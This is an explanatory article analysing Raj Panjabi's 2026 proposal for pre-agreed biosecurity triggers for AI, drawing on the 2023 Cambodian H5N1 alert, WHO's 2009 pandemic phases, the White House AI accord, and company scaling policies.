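# Raj Panjabi's call for triggers on AI biosecurity

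## The October 2026 article and what prompted it

Biosecurity is the set of measures against the deliberate misuse of biological materials, knowledge or tools. It first covered germ collections, laboratories and the people with access to them. In the past few years it has had to cover software too, because AI models now answer biology questions that used to need an expert. On 9 October 2026 the American magazine Fortune published a proposal on this problem by Raj Panjabi, a physician who ran biodefense policy at the White House for part of Joe Biden's presidency. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Panjabi argues that voluntary safeguards, which AI companies adopt, define and can change themselves, are too weak. He calls for triggers, each pairing a specific warning sign with a specific action, settled in advance.

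### Terms

Biosafety measures, such as gloves and air filters, guard against accidents and unintended releases. They are distinct from biosecurity measures, such as a supplier's check on who is ordering a dangerous microbe.

Much of the difficulty with AI comes from dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A company that made its model refuse every question about viruses would also turn away vaccine developers.

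The discussion involves two kinds of AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and can write code and essays and answer questions about biology. A biological design tool is narrower, and developers train it on biological data to predict or propose proteins or genetic sequences.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the means they already have, so a model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) observe in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that many researchers and policymakers concentrate on how much AI can help people who are not experts.

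A genetic sequence on a screen is a string of letters. It becomes physical DNA when someone orders it from a company that makes DNA or enters it into a benchtop machine that makes short stretches. Panjabi's proposal is mostly about that step and the laboratory work that follows.

### Who Raj Panjabi is

Panjabi was special assistant to the president and senior director for global health security and biodefense from 2022 to 2023, according to the Fogarty International Center's *At the intersection of medicine and community-based health* (2023). The post belongs to the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy across the government. He served in the administration from February 2021 to August 2023, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Former Head of White House Global Health Security and Biodefense* (2023). Before he moved to the council,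 he was the US malaria coordinator.

"Top biosecurity official" is the headline's description of Panjabi, whose title was senior director. It rests on phrases like "the President's top health security and biodefense advisor", from the Milken Institute's *Raj Panjabi*, a profile published while he was in office. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Honorable Raj Panjabi* calls him "the top pandemic and health official at the National Security Council". These are friendly profiles of the kind institutions publish about their speakers and members, but their claim is fairly modest. A senior director leads the council's staff on a subject and coordinates departments that have their own chiefs. The Commission's biography credits Panjabi with coordinating more than $12 billion a year across 16 federal agencies. The headline is therefore fair for the White House but would be too strong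 for the government as a whole.

Panjabi's earlier career was in medicine and public health. He spent fourteen years as co-founder and chief executive of Last Mile Health, which uses digital technology to train health workers. He then led the President's Malaria Initiative, an $800 million programme working in 30 countries. He is now a senior partner at Flagship Pioneering, a firm that founds and finances biotechnology companies, and teaches at Harvard Medical School. The Commission's biography of him mentions AI once, as a way to help the biotechnology industry grow. He writes about AI as someone who has managed outbreaks, and the method he proposes comes from that work.

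He also sits on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded, non-governmental group of former senior policymakers, founded in 2014, that evaluates American biodefense and recommends improvements. Panjabi joined in November 2023 as an ex officio member and became a full commissioner in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Dr. Raj Panjabi takes on new role as commissioner* (2026). Before joining, he had publicly discussed the 2022 national biodefense strategy for the White House, in CSIS's *A Fireside Chat with Dr. Raj Panjabi on the National Biodefense Strategy*. Such a strategy was a leading recommendation of the Commission's 2015 report. One of the three measures in his Fortune article is also a Commission recommendation, which he says in the article, where he also discloses his membership.

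### The argument in outline

Panjabi argues that the early signs of a biological emergency are ambiguous, and that officials lose the decisive hours arguing over whether anything is happening. If they have agreed beforehand on one observable sign and how to respond to it, they will neither dismiss a real emergency nor escalate a false one. Panjabi remembers a 2023 alert about bird flu in Cambodia as working this way. He says nobody has made such an agreement for the risks that AI brings to biology, and he proposes three triggers to provide one.

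The first two steps rest largely on his experience in government. The third is a claim about the public record that anyone can check against company policies and the law. The fourth is a proposal, and whether it works depends on the details of each pairing.

Between the third and fourth steps, Panjabi distinguishes designing something harmful from making it. A model may be able to write a protocol, but carrying it out still requires a capable person, synthesized DNA, equipment and a laboratory. "AI has not yet dissolved those barriers," he writes. He takes this as a reason to put the warning signs and protections where work moves from the digital to the physical, while the barriers remain.

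| What Panjabi is watching for | The measure he pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Signs that a person with no advanced training in biology got past laboratory problems with AI's help, where only an expert's judgment would have done before | Independent evaluators red-team AI models before deployment |
| An order for an AI-generated sequence of concern at a DNA synthesis provider, or a run of one through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design tools |
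| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires | Wider screening at DNA synthesis providers, cloud laboratories and benchtop synthesizers |

Red-teaming a system means testing it by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. A sequence of concern is a genetic sequence that screening rules flag because it could contribute to serious harm. Watermarking here means building a mark into a tool's output so that others can later recognise where it came from. A cloud laboratory is automated and runs experiments for remote customers.

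Panjabi deliberately leaves cases of a model answering a dangerous question out of the table. Companies and journalists often report such answers, but he thinks they reveal little about whether anyone could act on them. All three of his signs concern what a person manages to do, or tries to get others to do, outside the chat window.

Some in the field think the laboratory barrier is weaker than this argument requires. Later the same month, Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote that their profession risks relying too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a sign that AI has replaced expert judgment could come late, or not at all if the misuse never required such judgment.

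### What Panjabi was responding to

Panjabi cites several recent events in the article, but two of his time references were out of date by publication. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, was signed "on Tuesday". It was signed on 29 September, ten days before Fortune published the piece. He also places an appeal to the UN Security Council in the previous week, though it was sixteen days old by then. Both phrases would fit a text written around the turn of the month. He also cites Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of biological misuse of its models.

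Panjabi spends the most time on a warning from Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, who has spoken about the world's unreadiness for epidemics since 2015. In July 2023 Gates was still calling the risks of AI "real but manageable". On 27 September 2026 he said on the television programme Meet the Press: "AI is certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths." *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the report to which Panjabi's article links, also quotes an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, published two days later, in which Gates was more specific about biology. AI's ability to "empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions", he said, "exists today".

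Gates also told Klein, "We crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year," a remark that *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes. As evidence for the cyber threshold, he pointed to models that find bugs in code that people had been checking for more than twenty years. For the bio threshold, Constantin reports that he said small groups with the latest AI tools can now design a new pathogen, which only nation states could do before. This is weaker support because it doesn't identify a test that a model passed early in 2026 and had failed before. Without such a test, it is hard to say exactly what was crossed, or when.

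Panjabi agrees with Gates that a line was crossed, but writes that the line concerns design and that "nothing followed" because no one had decided in advance what should happen when it was crossed. Gates described a threshold, a level of capability or risk that can be crossed with no action attached. Panjabi is asking for triggers, which would tie the crossing to an action decided in advance.

Gates's claim went beyond design, because anyone AI has empowered to kill hundreds of millions must also be able to do the laboratory work. Panjabi says AI has not brought anyone that far, so the two men disagree about the present more than the article suggests. "Nothing followed" is also too strong if taken literally. In the same interview, Gates complained that Anthropic had set the filters on two of its models, Mythos and Fable, too high, so that people asking about cancer end up with a smaller model.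 Such filters are a response to biological risk, and a burdensome one for honest users. But a company chose them and can change them, which is the gap Panjabi has in mind.

Gates and Panjabi also want different remedies. Gates told Meet the Press that the government should require developers to build in monitoring and safeguards, with records that let authorities see how people use the models. He described to Klein a supervisory layer for all models. Open-source models could stay free and customisable, but they would have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place. This supervision would be permanent and would not depend on a warning sign. Gates was also blunter than Panjabi about the companies, saying "You can't rely on the industry to self-regulate here."

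Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made the appeal to the UN. He spoke by video on 23 September 2026 at a Security Council meeting that France had convened. In *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, Stanciuc (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei said the two main risks were misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and models advancing beyond their developers' control. He said that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

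The news reports paraphrase his proposal for a ban. Stanciuc reports that he asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, write that he called on nations to agree not to let AI build such weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) presents the ban as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support, and lists systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying the results as his next proposal. The ban was therefore an opening item in a longer programme, but Panjabi's one sentence on the speech leaves out the rest.

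It was also the easiest item to agree to. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already obliges its members never to develop biological weapons, whatever tools they use, but it has no inspectorate to check that they comply. A ban aimed at AI would probably add little unless it came with some means of verification. Other speakers asked for shared definitions and standards, which any system of triggers would also need, because governments can hardly tie an action to an event that each of them defines differently. Xinhua reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do.

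The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the company leaders were saying starkly that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", and he rejected new international structures to restrain it, Borenstein and Peltz report. Six days later the companies signed the voluntary accord.

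## What makes a warning sign a trigger

A trigger in Panjabi's sense has three parts: an observable event, an action to take when it happens, and a prior agreement among the people involved to respond to that event with that action.

A trigger needs both an event and an action. Without the event, it is only a general promise to be careful. If a company promises to tighten its protections as the risks grow, for example, nobody outside it can tell when it should have done so. An event with no action attached is only a threshold, like the one Gates described.

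Without prior agreement, people have to decide what counts as a warning sign and how to respond to it at the same time, when they already know what burdens the response will impose and on whom. Anyone who dislikes the response can then dispute the sign. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point to climate negotiations, where disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether the world has crossed it, can block joint action. They argue that a government needs to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a threshold is crossed.

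An alert is a piece of news that starts an enquiry. Most alerts come to nothing, and officials use a trigger to decide which ones call for more than an enquiry.

People who work on AI policy already call this structure an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: if a developer finds that its model can meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying biological or other weapons of mass destruction, then it will add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Mengesha and colleagues find such commitments attractive because they fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. Panjabi adds a case from government in which, by his account, the idea worked, and a preference for signs that are less open to interpretation than "meaningfully assist".

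### The Cambodian alert of 2023

In early 2023, Panjabi's team was reviewing U.S. plans for pandemic influenza when the White House Situation Room notified him of two infections in a remote Cambodian village. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

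Panjabi told him to wait. His team had already decided that the sign of a real emergency would be sustained human-to-human transmission. A sick child can pass bird flu to a parent who nurses her without the virus spreading any further. Transmission has to continue through the community to cause a pandemic.

The team then worked with health officials to get surveillance data from nearby emergency rooms and compared them with earlier years. The numbers were no higher than expected. Panjabi told the adviser that the President did not need to hear about it, and that he would report back if the facts changed. Emergency-room totals could not have shown whether the daughter infected her father, because two patients would barely change them. But a virus spreading through a whole district would probably raise the totals, so they were a suitable check for this warning sign.

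The World Health Organization (WHO, 2023), the UN's health agency, reported on 26 February that the girl, who was 11, fell ill on 16 February. She entered the national children's hospital on 21 February, tested positive that day and died the next. Cambodia notified WHO on 23 February, the same day a laboratory confirmed her father's infection. Health workers had found twelve close contacts, four with symptoms, and all except the father tested negative.

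For a day or two, it was also publicly unclear whether the virus had spread between people. On 24 February, with eleven test results pending, Fortune (2023) quoted WHO's Sylvie Briand wondering whether the first patient had infected others. "We are really concerned," she said. A day later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) attributed the infections to birds in its *H5N1 Update* (2023) and noted that this type of the virus had circulated in Cambodian poultry for many years. In its notice of 26 February, WHO assessed the risk to the general population as low. On 1 March, its representative in Cambodia said there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission, according to Gavi's *No ‘human-to-human infection’ of bird flu in Cambodia*.

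These reports support Panjabi's decision with different evidence, namely the tests on contacts, the genetic sequence and the dead poultry in the village. None of them mentions emergency rooms. They also disagree about whether the father was ill. WHO's February notice says he had no symptoms, as does *Cluster of avian influenza in Cambodia*, from ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency. But in a joint assessment with two other international agencies on 27 March, WHO (2023) described a mild illness that began on the same day as his daughter's. Falling ill on the same day would suggest that both caught the virus from the same birds, because if one had infected the other, the second would normally have fallen ill some days later. If the father was never ill, that argument no longer applies, but the negative tests still support Panjabi's decision.

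Panjabi gives no date for the alert, so we can't tell which of these findings he had when he advised waiting. He is also vague about who had agreed to the sign. He writes that "We had already agreed," but later calls it "the threshold I gave the national security adviser in 2023", which reads as if the adviser first heard of it during the alert. If so, the agreement was within one team, which is better than none but much weaker than an agreement among everyone who would have to act.

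The same outbreak set off another trigger, which Panjabi doesn't mention. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, require a government to notify WHO immediately when a laboratory confirms a human infection with a new influenza virus that could cause a pandemic, even if the patient isn't ill. The event is the laboratory result, the action is the notification, and the agreement is legally binding. Because of this rule, officials abroad heard about the outbreak in a village in Prey Veng province within days.

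### How much a sign should change minds

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why the choice of sign matters so much. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 1 in 200 alerts like the Cambodian one is the start of a real emergency. Suppose also that the agreed sign appears in 90% of the real ones and in 2% of the false ones. Among 20,000 such alerts, the counts would be these:

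| | Sign appears | Sign does not appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| False alarm | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
| All alerts | 488 | 19,512 | 20,000 |

An official who sees the sign is looking at one of 488 alerts, of which 90 are real. As a formula:

P(real, given the sign) = (0.005 × 0.90) / (0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.18

The sign therefore raises the probability that the alert is real from 0.5% to about 18%. Even with a good sign, a false alarm is still more likely, because real emergencies are so rare. If the official looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the alert is one of 19,512, of which 10 are real, so the probability falls to about 0.05%.

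A sign that is also common in false alarms makes a poor trigger. Suppose officials had chosen "a second infection in the same family" as a trigger, and that this appears in 90% of real emergencies but also in 40% of false alarms, since families share their chickens. Seeing it would raise the probability of a real emergency only from 0.5% to about 1.1%. The alert that reached the Situation Room already reported such an infection, and it could easily have frightened people into acting.

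Sustained transmission takes time to become visible, so an early check can miss it. If only 30% of real emergencies would show the sign by the time officials look, a clean result lowers the probability of an emergency from 0.5% to 0.36%. A single early check would have settled little, so Panjabi's promise to come back if the facts changed was a necessary part of the decision.

### Where action should start

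Whether an 18% probability is enough to act on depends on F, the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M, the extra harm from failing to act in a real emergency. Acting is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents, p × M, exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm, (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability that the emergency is real. This means p must be higher than F / (F + M).

The same warning sign can't serve equally well as a trigger for briefing the President and for ordering vaccines, because the two actions are justified at different probabilities of a pandemic. Suppose that missing a pandemic would be ten times as bad as ordering vaccines for nothing. Officials should then order vaccines once the probability reaches 1/11, or about 9%. An alert without the sign, at 0.5%, falls well short of this, but an alert with the sign exceeds it. A needless briefing does much less harm.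 If a missed briefing would be a thousand times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is about 0.1%, which the alert alone already exceeds. On these numbers, Panjabi could justify waiting for a short check before briefing the President, but he could justify dropping the matter only because the check came back clean. If the check came too early to be of much use, the probability was still 0.36%, and he should have briefed the President.

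American officials faced the same choice in 1976 and left out one of the harms. They feared that swine flu would cause a pandemic like that of 1918 and set out to vaccinate almost the whole population. The pandemic never came. *The Swine Flu Affair*, by Neustadt and Fineberg, recounts that the government later withheld influenza vaccine after its use was linked with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses and sometimes kills. The book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, reports how Stallones, a scientist interviewed for the book, saw the reasoning of the government's vaccine advisers. They considered four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme, and public health suffered only if a pandemic came without a programme. That amounts to setting F at zero, and under the formula any probability above zero then justifies action.

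Neustadt and Fineberg thought this simplistic. In their view, officials should have separated making the vaccine, which had a tight deadline, from mass vaccination, which could have waited for "a trigger everyone could understand", such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted advisers to put numbers on their judgments, which health officials at the time were proud of refusing to do. Failing that, they recommended asking what evidence would justify changing course, and to what, as one adviser, Alexander, had in effect done. President Ford heard only that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, so he had no grounds for changing his mind as the summer passed without new cases.

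### The pandemic phases of 2009

WHO later built a trigger system for the whole world, which drew heavy criticism in its first pandemic. The 2009 version had six phases, based on how far a new influenza virus had spread. Phase 4 meant verified human-to-human transmission able to sustain outbreaks in a community, which is in effect the sign Panjabi used in 2023. Phase 5 meant such outbreaks in two countries in one WHO region, and Phase 6 meant they had also reached a country in another region. At Phase 6, countries were to carry out their national pandemic plans.

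The definitions did not include the severity of the illness. Planners had spent a decade thinking mostly about H5N1, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. The 2009 virus was H1N1, and the vast majority of people who caught it did not need hospital care. It also crossed borders within days, so the planned rapid containment was never feasible.

An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reviewed what happened, and WHO published its findings in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). The committee judged the phase structure "needlessly complex", with more stages than there were different responses, and more useful for planning than for running an operation. It also criticised the lack of a consistent, understandable measure of severity. WHO had confused the public about what a pandemic was, because one of its web pages spoke of "enormous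 numbers of deaths and illness" while the official definition was based only on spread. WHO then altered some pages without notice, which suspicious readers took for a quiet change of definition.

Some governments had advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared Phase 6, and critics accused WHO of hurrying the declaration to enrich the companies. The committee found no evidence of this and concluded that WHO had delayed until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. But when money depends on a declaration, people will question the motives of whoever makes it, and a trigger for AI would probably attract the same suspicion from companies that stood to lose from it.

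The committee proposed fewer phases, perhaps only three, and wanted WHO to measure severity every flu season as a separate guide to decisions. It didn't recommend adding severity to the definition. Severity stayed very uncertain through the middle of 2009, past the time when countries needed to order vaccine, and the early figures were alarming. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. A trigger that required a firm estimate of severity would have come too late for the vaccine orders, and one based on the first estimates might have produced the same overreaction.

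WHO went further in its 2013 revision, set out in *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), which describes the earlier planning guidance as "overly rigid". Countries that had prepared for a severe pandemic appeared unable to adapt to a moderate one. The new phases only describe how a virus is spreading. WHO now advises each country to act on its own assessment of its risks, so a change of phase no longer serves as a global trigger for action.

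This counts against Panjabi's confidence in the method, though less than it might seem. In 2023 officials already knew how deadly H5N1 was. By WHO's count it had killed 458 of the 873 people with reported infections since 2003. They did not know whether it could spread, so spread was the right sign. In 2009 spread was obvious within days but severity was unknown, so a sign based on spread gave little guidance on how hard to respond. The duty to notify WHO of a single case also survived, presumably because sending a message takes so little effort. The experience favours several modest triggers, each with a sign that measures what its action is meant to address, over a single sign that triggers every action.

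### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Public laboratories and health ministries count outbreaks. During the H1N1 pandemic, 155 countries shared more than 26,000 samples with WHO's partner laboratories, and in 2023 Cambodia put the genetic sequence of the girl's virus in a public database, where scientists abroad could examine it. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where developers see most of what their models can do and what customers do with them. Mengesha and colleagues note that the danger thresholds developers publish differ substantially between companies, and that no one can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They add that commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to outweigh voluntary restraint.

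A laboratory can find a virus in a sample, but testers have to infer an AI capability from how a model, or a person using it, performs on a set of tasks. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers chose the wrong tasks or did not try hard enough. People who intend harm will also hide what they are doing.

The invented numbers in the Bayes example are also harder to replace with real ones for AI than for H5N1. Officials assessing H5N1 could look back on twenty years of human infections, none of which had led to sustained transmission, but there is no such series of alerts for AI. Nobody knows whether 1 in 200 alerts or 1 in 20,000 would be real, or how often a given sign would appear in a harmless case, so two competent experts could reach very different estimates from the same evidence.

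The best reply is that influenza surveillance did not always exist either and is still patchy. When WHO gathered experts in 2007 to plan for a pandemic, countries had no universally agreed definition of a case. According to the 2011 review that WHO published, some countries still could not detect and report an infection with the new virus nearly a year after the pandemic. As few as 10% of the countries that answered a questionnaire had fully built the capacities that the regulations require, and the regulations contain no enforceable sanctions. Triggers can work with data this poor if governments have a duty to report and outside laboratories can check the results. On this view, the lack of public surveillance for AI is a reason to build it. Some of the evidence is already outside the AI companies, because DNA orders go to other firms, which can examine them without anyone's permission.

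That is a good reply, and it fits Panjabi's proposal, but it also reveals something odd about his list. He writes that each of his AI triggers "has an action paired with it", yet two of the three actions are mainly ways of detecting the sign. Independent red-teaming would show whether a model can stand in for expert judgment, and tracing tools would identify an AI-designed sequence in an order. These correspond to the emergency-room data in the Cambodian case. The responses in that case were a briefing for the President and billions of dollars for vaccines, and Panjabi names no equivalent for these two signs. The third action, wider screening of DNA orders, is closer to a response, but it would do the most good if it were in place before the sign appeared.

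## Voluntary safeguards: the White House accord and company frameworks

Panjabi claims that nobody has agreed on triggers for AI and biology. The White House accord, AI companies' newest public commitment when he wrote, supports this claim. The companies' own safety frameworks fit it less well, because two companies had tied levels of biological capability to specific protections, and both acted on those commitments in 2025.

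### What the six companies signed

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It concerns AI in general, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

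The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

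| Layer in the September accord | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
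| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer includes biosecurity among the risks that companies should monitor, alongside cybersecurity and chemical threats. The signatories did not define a dangerous level of biological capability or agree on what a company should do if it finds one, beyond a general duty to remedy problems. They also set no penalties and named no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out.

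So the accord specifies actions but no events that would trigger them. Its four layers apply at all times, and the December dates are fixed regardless of what a model or its users do. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what those controls should do. The accord also covers only model developers. If someone ordered an AI-generated sequence of concern, which is one of Panjabi's signs, the order would go to a DNA synthesis provider that has made no commitments under the accord.

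Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. The companies also wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

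It is unclear whether Trump would support such a law. On the day of the signing he promised not to back calls for guardrails. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The two November remarks are compatible if he would accept only limits that companies adopt themselves, without a regulator to enforce them, which is roughly what the accord already offers.

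The task force may produce something closer to a trigger. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover biosecurity and started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But one of the leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards. If these events were clearly defined, the system would pair an event with an action, much as the health regulations pair a single human infection with a message to WHO. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification, though they have no new rule for punishing it.

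### If-then commitments before the accord

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the general case for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his version, a developer whose model has a specified dangerous capability must delay releasing the model, or even developing it further, until the agreed protections are in place.

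Karnofsky saw a political advantage in this form, because people who disagree about when or whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away gives up very little by promising to respond to it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, which he disclosed, so he was not a neutral observer.

Anthropic had already written such commitments into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter protections at each level. Level 3 applied to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, biological or similar weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company explained in *Activating AI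 Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its tests could no longer rule out level 3 capabilities as they had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had them.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the level 3 protections. Programs called classifiers check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also manually vets users who need an exemption, rewards outsiders who find weaknesses, and maintains controls against theft of the model.

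In July 2025, two months after Anthropic took a similar step, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology under its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version of the framework defines High models as those that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and requires adequate safeguards before their release. Models that could enable experts to develop highly dangerous new threats fall under a higher level, Critical, and need safeguards during development as well. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and described treating it as High as a precaution.

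Both companies had written down a biological warning sign and a response, and carried out the response when the sign might have appeared. They acted even though the probability was low, which makes sense when a false alarm would mainly inconvenience some biologists and a missed emergency could cause mass death. Panjabi's claim is therefore too broad, since trigger-action discipline has been applied to AI and biology and has worked at least once at each of two leading companies.

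Panjabi could fairly answer that these levels concern what a model might help someone do, whereas his own signs concern what people do. Each company's response also covers only its own model, and each company set its commitments alone.

### Who moves the line

A company that sets its own level also judges whether a model has reached it, and can change the level later. Anthropic's record in 2026 is the best documented, partly because it publishes so much about itself.

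In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone produce known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It concluded that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because the work kept the company in a position to do other beneficial things. Those judgments may be right, but an outside judge would probably have asked for more evidence before counting Anthropic's continued place among the leading companies as a benefit.

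By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026) of that month has a section on the change. The company also disclosed a serious lapse. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and the company downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably less than one might infer from the number of exchanges. Still, the lapse shows that a safeguard can exist on paper and be missing in practice for most of a year. The public learned of it because the company chose, or felt obliged by its own policy, to investigate and disclose it.

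In the same month, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on another model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). This may well have been a good decision, since Bill Gates was still complaining in late September that the filters got in the way of people asking about cancer. A regulator would probably have taken longer to make it. But Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree, so it could have made a worse decision just as quickly.

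The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. Under the original policy, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. When announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and presented the changes as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic (2026) lists four later versions on its policy page, the last in force since 8 July.

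*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, does not treat the February change as a broken promise. It notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals made no similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the old policy was binding. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, is harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

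With the removal, Anthropic gave up its last resort, the promise to stop if protections fell short. In Panjabi's terms, part of a trigger had turned back into a threshold. The biological protections themselves were still in place for the company's most capable model that February.

Anthropic's reasoning has some force, as the rule for when to pause shows: p > F / (F + M), where p is the probability that a pause is necessary, F is the loss from a needless pause, and M is the extra harm from failing to make a necessary one. Suppose, for illustration, that M is 100 times F. A company should then pause once p exceeds about 1%. If rivals will soon sell an equally capable model, so that pausing alone would prevent only a fiftieth of the harm, M falls to twice F and the company should pause only if p exceeds about 33%. The danger to the public is the same in both cases, but one company's pause now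 prevents much less harm. If every company paused at once, the pause would prevent as much harm as before.

Anthropic's risk reports now make a similar distinction. They assess the risk the company adds to what other developers already impose and, separately, the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. A promise that depends on the first assessment will weaken whenever another developer is careless.

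California has put part of this system into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed exactly a year before the accord, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also sets a trigger by requiring developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

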